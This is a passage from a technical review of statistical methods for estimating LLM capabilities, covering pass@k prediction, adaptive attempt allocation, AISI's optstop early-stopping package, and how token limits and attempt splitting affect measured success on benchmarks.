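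They did separate the two on artificial data, with 64 tasks whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a budget of 256 attempts. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting pass@1,000, in percentage points.

| | Equal sampling | Fewest-successes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discretised fit | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the fit. With the beta-binomial fit, the new allocation rule lowers the error only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges for the two mean squared errors overlap. The test is also easy. An even spread is a beta distribution, so the fit already assumes the right family of curves. The true pass@1,000 is 99.9%, so a guess of 100% would have done about as well.

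The allocation rule helped most when a benchmark had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. In one artificial example, a single task had *p* = 0.0001 and all the others had *p* between 0.1 and 0.3. Each easy task quickly produced a success, which left almost the whole budget for the hard one. When most tasks are hard, few attempts can be moved from easy tasks to hard ones, so the rule allocates attempts much as equal sampling does.

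### The hardest tasks don't deserve the most attempts

Kazdan and colleagues support their rule with a calculation for the plug-in estimate of pass@k. If the evaluator knew every *p* and had a large budget, the variance of this estimate would be lowest with attempts in proportion to

√(*p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k* − 1))

The paper concludes that for large *k*, the budget should favour tasks with low *p*. This holds only down to *p* = 1/(2*k*), where the expression, like the noise in a pass@k estimate, is largest. For pass@1,000, tasks with *p* = 0.0005 should therefore get the most attempts. A task a hundred times harder should get only about a sixth as many, because its pass@1,000 is close to zero and further attempts would barely change the estimate, and an impossible task should get none.

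An evaluator using the fewest-successes rule can't follow this advice, because the rule can't distinguish an impossible task from one that needs a few more attempts. The table shows how different plans would divide the 240 attempts among the eight tasks. The second and third plans require the evaluator to know every *p*. The last column gives averages for the fewest-successes rule, which doesn't require this. Figures are rounded.

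| *p* | Equal sampling | Most tasks solved | Most precise pass@30 | Fewest successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 29 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 46 | 55 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 70 | 87 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 72 | 83 | 56 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 109 |

### How the impossible task absorbs the budget

The impossible task gets 45% of the budget under the fewest-successes rule. It always has zero successes, so the evaluator never returns to a task once the model has solved it. The evaluator cycles through the unsolved tasks, and each time the model solves one, the others get a larger share. Once the model has solved the other seven, every remaining attempt goes to the impossible task. Solving those seven once each takes about 187 attempts on average, so with a budget of 1,000 the impossible task would get about 813.

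Even so, the model solves about 6.3 of the eight tasks on average, more than under equal sampling and slightly more than under the fixed plan for solving the most tasks. The fixed plan assumes every *p* is known, but it can't move attempts to other tasks after an early success.

The fewest-successes rule is a sensible way to solve many tasks when the evaluator knows nothing else about their difficulty. If the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, the chance that the next attempt at a task succeeds after *m* failures is α/(α + β + *m*). This chance falls with every failure, so the best choice is the one the rule makes, the unsolved task with the fewest attempts. The two aims require different choices when the evaluator knows more. An evaluator who knew every *p* and saw each result would work through the tasks from easiest to hardest, leaving the impossible one until last, and would solve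 about 6.7 on average.

Some tasks in real benchmarks behave like the impossible one. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. In the same study, Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because the answer key for one problem was wrong. Under the fewest-successes rule, that one problem could use up most of a large budget. A sensible precaution is to limit attempts at any unsolved task and have a person check tasks that reach the limit.

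### Why the allocation rule doesn't change the likelihood

Kazdan and colleagues argue that giving failing tasks more attempts doesn't distort the fit, because the fit uses only the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of the unknown quantities.

Suppose the model fails a task three times and then succeeds. The probability of this sequence is *p*(1 − *p*)³, whether the evaluator planned to make four attempts or to stop at the first success. The most likely value of *p* is 1/4 either way. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses a similar pair of experiments to illustrate the principle that only the likelihood should matter for drawing conclusions.

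*Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) gives a general proof for stopping rules, in a study of flood risks that engineers reassess just after a flood. The same reasoning covers the choice of the next task. The full probability of a record contains a factor for each result and a factor for each of the evaluator's choices. For example, if three tasks tie for the next attempt and the evaluator picks one at random, the factor for that choice is 1/3. This factor depends on the earlier results but not on any task's *p*. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant doesn't move its peak, so the fit can ignore the evaluator's choices.

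The raw success rate is still biased, because bias concerns the average over all the results that could have occurred, and the allocation rule affects how often each one occurs. Likelihood is only used to compare explanations for the results that did occur. On the eight tasks, the fewest-successes rule ends nearly every solved task's record on its first success, which raises the observed rate to about 33% on average, compared with a true average of 22%. The theorem of Nie and colleagues doesn't apply, since it covers rules that favour options with good results.

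Kazdan and colleagues also list unbiasedness as an advantage of maximum likelihood. This is not true in general when the budget is limited, as the bias from stopping at the first success shows. They prove only that, as the budget grows, the prediction approaches the value it would have if the evaluator knew every *p* exactly and fitted a beta distribution to those values. The proof also assumes that every *p* is above zero. If the benchmark contains an impossible task, the rule never returns to the solved tasks, and their success rates stay uncertain however large the budget is.

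Statisticians have long disagreed about how much weight to give the likelihood argument. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes that ordinary confidence intervals depend on the stopping rule even when the likelihood doesn't. It also quotes Leonard Savage, who at first thought the likelihood principle obviously wrong and later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted it. An evaluator can use the beta-binomial fit without taking a side, but a valid likelihood doesn't guarantee that every estimate from the same data is unbiased.

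### When the argument fails

The choices must depend only on the results that enter the fit. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) warns that a stopping rule can itself carry information if it depends on the unknown quantity other than through those results. Suppose an engineer reads the failed attempts, sees that the model is far from a solution, and drops the task. That decision is evidence of a low *p* that a record of passes and failures doesn't contain. Stopping because money or time ran out is harmless if the shortage is unrelated to the tasks' difficulty.

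All tasks must also stay in the data, including those the evaluator has stopped sampling. In the distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, 54% of tasks fail all of their first ten attempts. If the evaluator deletes these tasks as uninformative, the remaining tasks have a pass@1,000 of 99.9%, compared with 78% for the whole benchmark. The fit can account for the difficulty of the failed tasks only if their ten failures are in the data.

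Even with complete data, the prediction can be wrong if the assumed distribution doesn't match the real one. Suppose half of the tasks have *p* = 0.9 and the other half have *p* = 0.001. A beta distribution can't form two narrow peaks, so it spreads some tasks over the values in between. Even with unlimited attempts, the fit would predict a pass@100 of about 75%, although the true value is 55%. An evaluator with at least 100 attempts per task would do better to use the unbiased pass@k estimator.

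Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, train a simple predictor to estimate *p* for each question from a model's internal activations, then calculate pass@k from that estimate without assuming a distribution. On 500 mathematics problems, the typical error for a single question's pass@64 was about 5 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other two. The method needs access to the model's internals and enough similar questions with known success rates to train the predictor. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often lack both.

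### When half of the tasks are impossible

Impossible tasks are particularly hard to model with a beta distribution, which gives every task some chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues examine an artificial benchmark of 100 tasks, half with *p* = 0.3 and half with *p* = 0, so the true pass@1,000 is 50%. They report that equal sampling produces predictions that are too high, because the fitted distribution gives the impossible tasks a small chance of success, and that the fewest-successes rule corrects the overestimate much faster.

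Fitting a beta distribution to typical results from this benchmark shows the size of the problem:

| Total attempts | Prediction with equal sampling | Prediction with fewest successes | True pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 60% | 50% |

The attempts spent on impossible tasks are useful here because longer runs of failures make it less plausible that these tasks are solvable within 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 attempts in total, each impossible task gets ten under equal sampling and about 17 under the fewest-successes rule. With 10,000, it gets 100 and about 197. But even under the fewest-successes rule, the prediction is still ten points too high after 10,000 attempts.

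A natural fix is to let the fit assign *p* = 0 to a share of the tasks and use a beta distribution for the rest. Kazdan and colleagues test such a version, and Levi's formula also allows for impossible tasks by putting a ceiling on pass@k. This would remove the main cause of the error on the half-impossible benchmark.

However, the data may not show whether the extra share is impossible. A task with *p* = 0.0001 fails 197 attempts in a row 98% of the time, so replacing the 50 impossible tasks with such tasks would usually change the record very little. Pass@1,000 would rise only from 50% to 55%, but pass@10,000 would rise to 82%. The ground truth in the main experiments has a similar limit, since 10,000 attempts per task can't reliably measure success rates below about 0.0001. Predictions about a misuser who can make many more attempts than the evaluator therefore depend mostly on an assumption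 about tasks on which the evaluator has seen only failures.

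## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The fewest-successes rule continues until the budget runs out. A precision-based rule can stop much sooner, because the evaluator decides in advance how precise the estimate must be and stops once it reaches that precision. This works well for measuring an average success rate, where further attempts eventually change the estimate very little. It is riskier for finding rare successes, because a long run of failures also makes the estimate look precise.

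In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published optstop, an open-source Python package that applies such a rule. Pilditch sets out the statistics behind it, and AISI's blog post *Optimal stopping* gives a shorter account. The package works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. According to AISI's documentation page *Early Stopping*, Inspect can check a stopping rule before every attempt and logs the attempts it skips. An evaluator can also run optstop on a finished evaluation, or in "shadow mode", where all planned attempts go ahead and optstop only records when it would have stopped.

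### Intervals for single tasks and for groups

A 97% credible interval is a range that contains the success rate with 97% probability, given the results and the assumptions of a statistical model. Optstop calculates one interval for each task and one for each group of tasks, usually all the tasks in one benchmark attempted by one model. It stops attempts at a task or a whole group when the corresponding interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.05 means the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way.

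For a pass-or-fail task with *s* successes in *n* attempts, the interval comes from the distribution

Beta(0.5 + *s*, 0.5 + *n* − *s*)

with a small adjustment that disappears by the fourteenth attempt. The group's interval comes from a hierarchical model, which assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a bell curve once they are converted to log-odds. The model estimates the centre and spread of that curve from all the results together, so a task with few attempts borrows information from the others. The group's interval is for the average success rate across tasks. Once it is narrow enough, optstop skips all remaining attempts in the group, even at tasks the model has never tried.

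Optstop also has a fallback, the stabilisation criterion, for intervals that narrow too slowly to reach the threshold. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is almost flat, provided the narrowing isn't speeding up again. AISI describes this as the point where there is nothing more to learn from the data. That claim is too strong when successes are rare, because a string of failures also produces a nearly flat line, and one success would widen the interval again. The fallback is also largely untested at its default settings, since Pilditch's test used a slope limit 100 times looser.

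Both criteria require tasks to be attempted in random order. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks sorted from easy to hard, with *p* = 0.98 for the first 500 and *p* = 0.02 for the rest. The group's interval would be narrower than 0.05 after roughly 150 attempts, and the evaluator would report a success rate of about 98%, although the true average is 50%. In random order, the first 150 attempts would include both successes and failures, so the interval would still be too wide and sampling would continue. Inspect can shuffle the tasks but doesn't by default.

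### How failures narrow the interval

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the estimated standard error is zero when every attempt fails, so a textbook interval based on it has no width. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for testing software engineering systems, includes a rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough, but it first requires a minimum number of attempts and also stops at a token budget. If an evaluator combined that rule with the textbook interval, sampling would stop at the minimum for any task whose attempts had all failed.

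The interval in optstop avoids this, but it still narrows much faster when every attempt fails than when results are mixed. With a threshold of 0.05, a task that succeeds half the time needs about 1,900 attempts before its interval is narrow enough, while a task that only fails needs 58. On a task with *p* = 0.02, there is a 31% chance that the first 58 attempts all fail, in which case the evaluator drops a task the model can solve. Like other rules that drop tasks after failures, this one biases the observed success rate downward on hard tasks.

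### The safeguard against missing rare successes

Pilditch includes a safeguard against this danger. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so a threshold of 0.05 requires an actual width of 0.01. The stabilisation criterion also becomes five times stricter.

After *n* failures and no successes, the interval is about 3/*n* wide, so an interval one fifth as wide takes about five times as many failures. The exact calculation gives about 295 failures instead of 58, or 237 more. The table shows how often a model would fail a solvable task that many times in a row.

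| *p* | 58 failures in a row | 295 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | almost never |
| 0.02 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 5% |
| 0.005 | 75% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 74% |

The safeguard therefore requires nearly as much evidence as the 299 failures needed to show that *p* is below 0.01. It protects well against missing a success rate of 2%, but offers little protection against missing one of 0.1%. It also can't add attempts beyond those the evaluator planned, so if the plan allows ten attempts per task, it can only stop optstop from using fewer than ten.

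Pilditch tested the safeguard at the group level on artificial data for 200 tasks with ten attempts each. In the hardest condition, the intended success rate was 1% and the actual rate was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 of the 2,000 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. If every task had a success rate of 0.65%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 46% after 120 attempts and less than 1% after 910. With a multiplier of ten or fifty instead of five, optstop used 1,590 to 1,920 attempts, and the estimate improved only slightly.

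However, the test set the safeguard to switch on below 10%, while the package's default is 1%. The estimate after 120 attempts was 2.7% because the group model starts from an assumption centred on 50%, which 120 attempts hadn't fully outweighed. If optstop compares that estimate with the 1% default, the safeguard would have stayed off and the evaluation would have stopped at the same point. The test supports the factor of five but doesn't show whether the safeguard would switch on in time at the default setting.

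The group safeguard also depends on the average success rate. That average is 22% for the eight tasks, so the safeguard would never engage for them, although three of the tasks are solvable and have a *p* of 0.05 or less. Pilditch recommends separate groups for tasks of different difficulty, which would give the hardest tasks their own average. Even then, the group model can't assign any task a success rate below about 0.25%, a limit that keeps the calculation stable. If the true average were 0.1%, the group's interval would exclude it no matter how many attempts the evaluator made.

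### The validation in nine settings

Pilditch validated optstop on three types of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) at three levels of performance. Eight of the nine settings had 200 tasks and one had 198, with ten planned attempts per task. He ran optstop in shadow mode, where all planned attempts still went ahead, so he could compare the score at the point where it would have stopped with the final score from the same run.

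Optstop would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. The score changed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Pilditch replayed the stored results in 15 random orders, optstop stopped early every time, but the savings for the rubric scores rose from a range of 57% to 92% to about 96%.

These savings are large and have little effect on the average, but no setting tested very low success rates, where stopping is most dangerous. The lowest pass-or-fail success rate was about 5%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on difficult mathematics problems. This is above the 1% threshold that triggers the safeguard, so the safeguard was never used.

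A small absolute change can also be large relative to a low score. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo setting, the full run scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the shortened one, with a 94% interval from −1.0 to +2.5 points. At a success rate of 5%, 2.5 points is half of the score. Pilditch tested whether the difference was negligible, defined as less than two points for pass-or-fail scores, and the result was inconclusive in this setting and two others. He then pooled all nine settings and found an average effect of 0.03 points. This is good evidence that early stopping doesn't generally raise or lower scores. It is weaker evidence about rare successes, because most of the pooled results come from settings where success was common.

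### Two suites with the same average

In the pass-or-fail settings, all the savings came from the group rule. Ten failures or ten successes in a row leave a single task's interval about 0.25 wide, so no task could reach a threshold of 0.05 within its ten planned attempts. Optstop stopped because the estimate of the average was precise enough, although each task's own success rate was still very uncertain.

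The GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluation would have stopped after 318 attempts at 200 tasks, so at least 82 tasks would have had only one attempt. Four of the rubric and continuous settings stopped after 54 to 152 attempts, before some tasks had been attempted at all. The conference abstract by Pilditch says that the method "preserves full benchmark coverage". The August paper says, more accurately, that every task stays eligible for an attempt.

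This hardly matters for pass@1. But the subset estimator needs at least *k* attempts at every task, so it can give an unbiased estimate of pass@10 from the full run of ten attempts per task, and only of pass@1 from the shortened run.

Two suites can have the same average *p* but contain very different tasks. Suppose each has 200 tasks. In suite A, every task has *p* = 0.05. In suite B, 20 tasks have *p* = 0.5 and the other 180 are impossible, so the average is also 0.05.

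| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 5% | 5% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 10% |
| Tasks solved in ten attempts each, on average | 80 | 20 |

Under a width rule, both evaluations would stop after a few hundred attempts, with estimates of about 5% each. After one attempt per task, either suite would typically have about ten solved tasks, so the results would not distinguish the two suites. A second attempt at every task would help, because an average of five tasks in suite B would be solved twice, compared with 0.5 in suite A.

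For any average success rate *m*, pass@k must lie between

*m* and 1 − (1 − *m*)^k

The lower limit applies when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, because repeated attempts then add nothing. The upper limit applies when every task has the same *p*. If the average is 5%, pass@10 can be anywhere from 5% to 40%. For the eight tasks, which average 22%, the range is 22% to 92%, and the true value is 54%. Measuring the average more precisely does not narrow these ranges.

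The hierarchical model estimates how much success rates vary between tasks, so an evaluator could use it to calculate an interval for pass@k and stop sampling when that interval is narrow. But with only one attempt per task, the results contain almost no information about this variation, so the interval would depend mainly on the model's starting assumptions.

A safer rule for pass@10 is to give every task up to ten attempts and stop early only after a success. On average, this takes 1,605 of the 2,000 planned attempts in suite A and 1,840 in suite B, saving 20% and 8%. These savings are far below the 84% that optstop achieved at a similar average success rate, but most of optstop's saving comes from skipping attempts needed to estimate pass@10.

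### Moving attempts between prompts

Optstop determines whether to continue but doesn't use results to choose the next task. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, allocate attempts among prompts according to what each one might reveal. Their method estimates how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen level, such as 90%. It models each prompt's success rate with a separate beta distribution, so results on one prompt don't affect the estimates for others.

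Suppose the level is 90%. After five successes in five attempts, there is a 71% chance that a prompt's success rate is above that level, so its status is still uncertain. After three failures in three attempts, the chance is about one in 10,000, so no further attempts are needed. For each prompt, the method calculates how much one more attempt is expected to reduce the uncertainty in the total count. The greedy version picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction. A second version, Thompson sampling, adds some randomness to the choice.

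The researchers tested both on stored results from four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions. The greedy version matched the accuracy of equal sampling at full budget with 40% fewer attempts on GAIA, a set of web research questions, and 47% fewer on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers, it saved about half the attempts. On JailbreakBench, where the model refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, it saved no attempts at a level of 95%, because almost every prompt was equally hard to place. At levels of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84%.

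Accuracy here means closeness to the answer that the same statistical model would give after using all the stored attempts. The greedy version's advantage on the agent benchmarks nearly disappears when accuracy is instead measured against the number of prompts whose observed rate exceeded the level. By this simpler standard, with an average of ten attempts per prompt, equal sampling's error was 11% larger than the greedy version's on GAIA and 2% larger on ALFWorld. The simpler standard is noisy, since these benchmarks had only 20 stored attempts per prompt, but the reported savings are best read as savings in reaching the statistical model's final answer.

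The count can still provide information that an average leaves out. The GAIA agent succeeded on about 54% of attempts, but most likely only six of the 27 questions had a success rate above 90%.

How the method treats tasks that rarely succeed depends on the chosen level. At 90%, it stops sampling a prompt after a few failures, much like a rule that drops tasks early. At 1%, ten failures still leave a 65% chance that the success rate is above the level, and it takes about 300 failures to reduce that chance to 1.4%. The method would then keep returning to failing tasks, which is what an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability wants. Kher and colleagues tested no level below 50%, so we don't know how much the method would save in that case.

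The greedy version can also leave prompts untried when the budget is very small. With a budget equal to one attempt per prompt, it tried 67% of the prompts on GAIA and 26% on JailbreakBench. With four times that budget, it tried every prompt on all four benchmarks.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

When Pilditch reordered the stored pass-or-fail and continuous results, all 90 shortened runs gave an interval that contained the full run's estimate. But that estimate can differ from the true success rate. In a separate simulation where he knew the true rate, 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

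Early stopping can't be the cause, since that simulation gave every task ten attempts. More likely, the interval describes the average for the tasks in the benchmark, while the simulation compared it with the average for the wider population those tasks came from. In this simulation, the choice of tasks adds as much variance as the attempts do, and omitting that variance would by itself reduce the coverage of a 94% interval to about 82%. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark therefore needs a wider interval than the one optstop uses to decide when to stop.

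Kher and colleagues tested how often their 90% intervals contained the correct count, using two AI judges that score answers from 1 to 5. They knew the correct count because they simulated the scores from each judge's known probabilities. The intervals contained it in 98% to 100% of runs with adaptive sampling, compared with 78% for equal sampling with one of the judges. Adaptive sampling also reached equal sampling's accuracy with 81% to 88% fewer attempts.

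Those results come from a flexible model that allows any pattern of scores. A second model assumed that each answer's scores cluster around a single value, but one judge sometimes gave the same answer scores at both ends of the scale. Coverage then fell to between 13% and 23%. Adaptive sampling made this worse by concentrating attempts on the answers with split scores, so the intervals narrowed quickly around the wrong result.

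The likelihood argument for ignoring the stopping rule depends on the statistical model being right. It also doesn't guarantee that intervals will contain the true value at the stated rate over many evaluations. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) addresses the second problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. An evaluator can check the interval after every question and stop at any time without losing the guarantee, whereas an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. The guarantee applies to the average benchmark score, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about pass@k.

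## Cutting off an attempt: token limits and predicted failure

The rules described so far set the number of attempts and let each one run to its end. But an agent can use millions of tokens in a single attempt. An evaluator can reduce this by setting a token limit in advance or by stopping an attempt once it looks likely to fail. Evaluators usually score the stopped attempt as zero in both cases, but the meaning of that zero depends on why the attempt stopped.

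### A preset limit and a predicted failure

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 attempts, and 20 succeed within a million tokens. The evaluator can afford to continue only 20 of the other 80, up to ten million tokens each. If a random draw picks those 20 and five succeed, about a quarter of all 80 would probably have succeeded. The estimated success rate at ten million tokens is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 5/20 = 0.40

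Suppose instead that a predictor picks the 20 most promising attempts to continue, and eight succeed. The same calculation gives 0.52, which is too high because the 60 stopped attempts were less promising than the 20 that continued. Counting all 60 as failures gives 0.28. If 12 of them would have succeeded, the true rate is 0.40 and this estimate is too low. The evaluator can't tell from the results how many would have succeeded, because none of the 60 ran to the end.

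Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) make the same distinction formally in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. They study agents that report a probability of success at every step, and ask how to score those reports when an attempt ends early. Their method assumes that, for a given task, the cut-off point is independent of when the attempt's outcome would have become clear. A fixed limit on steps or computing power meets this condition, but stopping an attempt because it seems likely to fail violates it.

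In the exact version of Raghu and colleagues' score, a cut-off attempt counts partly as a success, in proportion to its chance of succeeding if it had continued from that point. Estimating this chance requires continuing the same attempt many times, so a simpler version sets it to zero. Raghu and colleagues prove that the simpler version rewards accurate forecasts of success before the cut-off, which can be much less likely than eventual success.

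Let *p*(*L*) be the probability that an attempt succeeds within *L* tokens, which never falls as *L* grows. If the evaluator stops attempts at a preset limit of *L* tokens, a score of zero correctly records that the attempt didn't succeed within that limit. It misleads only if the evaluator presents it as evidence about longer attempts. If the evaluator instead stops an attempt early because a predictor expects it to fail, the zero is a forecast, which can be wrong even for the limit the evaluator chose.

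### Cumulative success curves

An attempt with a limit of ten million tokens also shows what would have happened with one million, as long as the log records when the success came. If the first correct answer comes after three million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at every lower limit and a success at every higher one. Averaging over attempts gives a cumulative success curve, which shows the success rate at each limit up to the largest one tested. This assumes that the model would work the same way under a lower limit, which may not be true if it is told how many tokens it has.

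In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured such curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment covered five of the benchmarks and six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, they reused earlier results. Ten models had attempted 71 short hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. Both groups included Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

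In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold. Whenever its working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, so an attempt could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once. It could also submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. Each task received five attempts under each of two feedback conditions:

- **No feedback.** After each submission, the model learned only that its answer had been saved.
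- **Correctness feedback.** The model learned whether its answer was correct, or its partial score on the medical benchmark. A fully correct answer ended the attempt.

The cybersecurity benchmarks had five attempts per task, all with correctness feedback. In the main experiment, an attempt on a pass-or-fail benchmark counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

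### Gains beyond the usual limits

The table compares success at the usual token limit for each benchmark with success at the new one, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where published evaluations use a range of limits, the table treats the highest as the usual one. The limits count every token the model reads or writes, so an agent that rereads its earlier work at each step reaches them quickly. The last column gives the average gain in success per tenfold increase in tokens.

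| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
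| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small because its token limit rose by only 37%. Relative to the increase in tokens, it gained more than Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million, so these scores are lower bounds on what the models could achieve with more tokens.

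The FrontierMath result is less certain than it appears in the table. With 12 tasks, each is worth 8.3 percentage points, so the gain is about one and a half tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that some of these public problems may have been in the training data of newer models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the gain comes from submitting more answers. The models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they didn't. With feedback, a model can keep trying until the grader accepts an answer, so a single attempt resembles several attempts with a perfect checker. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have guessed the answers this way. An ordinary user with a hard question has no grader to check each answer, although an attacker often does.

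Many attempts also ended well before the token limit. A repetition guard stopped an attempt when a language model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Unlike a preset limit, this rule depends on how the attempt is going. When models received feedback, the token limit ended only 1% of the unsuccessful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 14% on FrontierMath and 39% on Terminal-Bench, and the guard ended the rest.

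The flat curve for SWE-Bench Pro between 16 and 30 million tokens therefore partly reflects how few attempts were still running. Many of the stopped attempts were probably stuck, since the model was invited to try a different approach after every submission. But attempts that ended at ten million tokens can't show what the model would have achieved with another 20 million.

### Why a low limit hides more of a newer model's ability

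Newer models usually reached higher success rates at the largest token limits. On both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the newer model did better in 14 of the 15 pairs of models. On these two benchmarks and the short hacking tasks, newer models' success rates also tended to rise more steeply as the limit increased. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving.

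A low limit can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Suppose an older model solves 20% of tasks with one million tokens and 25% with ten million, while a newer one solves 25% and 50%. An evaluator who tests only at one million tokens would report an improvement of five percentage points instead of 25. But on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, how steeply scores rose with more tokens had little relation to a model's age.

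The researchers attribute most of the improvement to newer models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. They count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts succeed, to exclude lucky results. That makes sense for tracking trends, but it also excludes rare successes, which matter too when the capability is dangerous. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, five attempts will produce at least one success 41% of the time but at least two only 8% of the time.

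### One long attempt or ten short ones

With a fixed number of tokens, an evaluator can make one long attempt or several short ones. If the total is *B* tokens, one long attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*B*). For *k* independent attempts of *B*/*k* tokens each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [1 − *p*(*B*/*k*)]^k

Ten short attempts can match one long attempt that has a 60% chance of success, even if each short one has only about a 9% chance. But the short attempts will all fail on a task that takes more than *B*/10 tokens. The next table shows both cases for two invented tasks and a total of ten million tokens.

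| | One long attempt | One short attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with a quick solution | 30% | 10% | 65% |
| Task that needs two million tokens | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **5%** | **33%** |

Pass@10 from short attempts is higher than the long attempt's success rate on the first task and lower on the second. An evaluator can't learn from the short attempts whether the model can solve the second task, even by raising *k*.

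McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison with their recorded attempts. They estimated what ten short attempts would have achieved by counting only successes within the first tenth of the total tokens and applying the subset estimator for pass@k. The last column shows the total number of tokens at which ten short attempts became better than one long one.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Crossover |
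|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the two question-answering benchmarks, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt at all but the smallest token totals. On the three where the model works with tools, one long attempt was better until the total was close to the largest one tested. At that point, each short attempt had about a million tokens on FrontierMath and two to three million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long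 one.

The comparison gives each side the same token allowance, but the two sides may not use the same number of tokens. If the repetition guard stops a long attempt after three similar answers, the rest of its allowance goes unused, while ten short attempts get ten fresh starts. This favours the short attempts, especially on HealthBench, where the guard ended nearly every attempt.

The HealthBench result also depends on a noisy grader. For this comparison, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if its best answer scored above 0.38 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They checked the grader against two stronger models and found that it scored 17% of answers at least 0.20 too high and 18% at least 0.20 too low. Pass@10 needs only one of ten attempts to pass, so errors that raise a score matter more than errors that lower it. The researchers' argument that these errors cancel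 out therefore holds for an average but not for pass@10. If the errors were independent, 84% of sets of ten answers would contain at least one that scored at least 0.20 too high. Errors tended to cluster on particular questions, so the true figure is lower, but the grader probably accounts for part of the 28-point gain.

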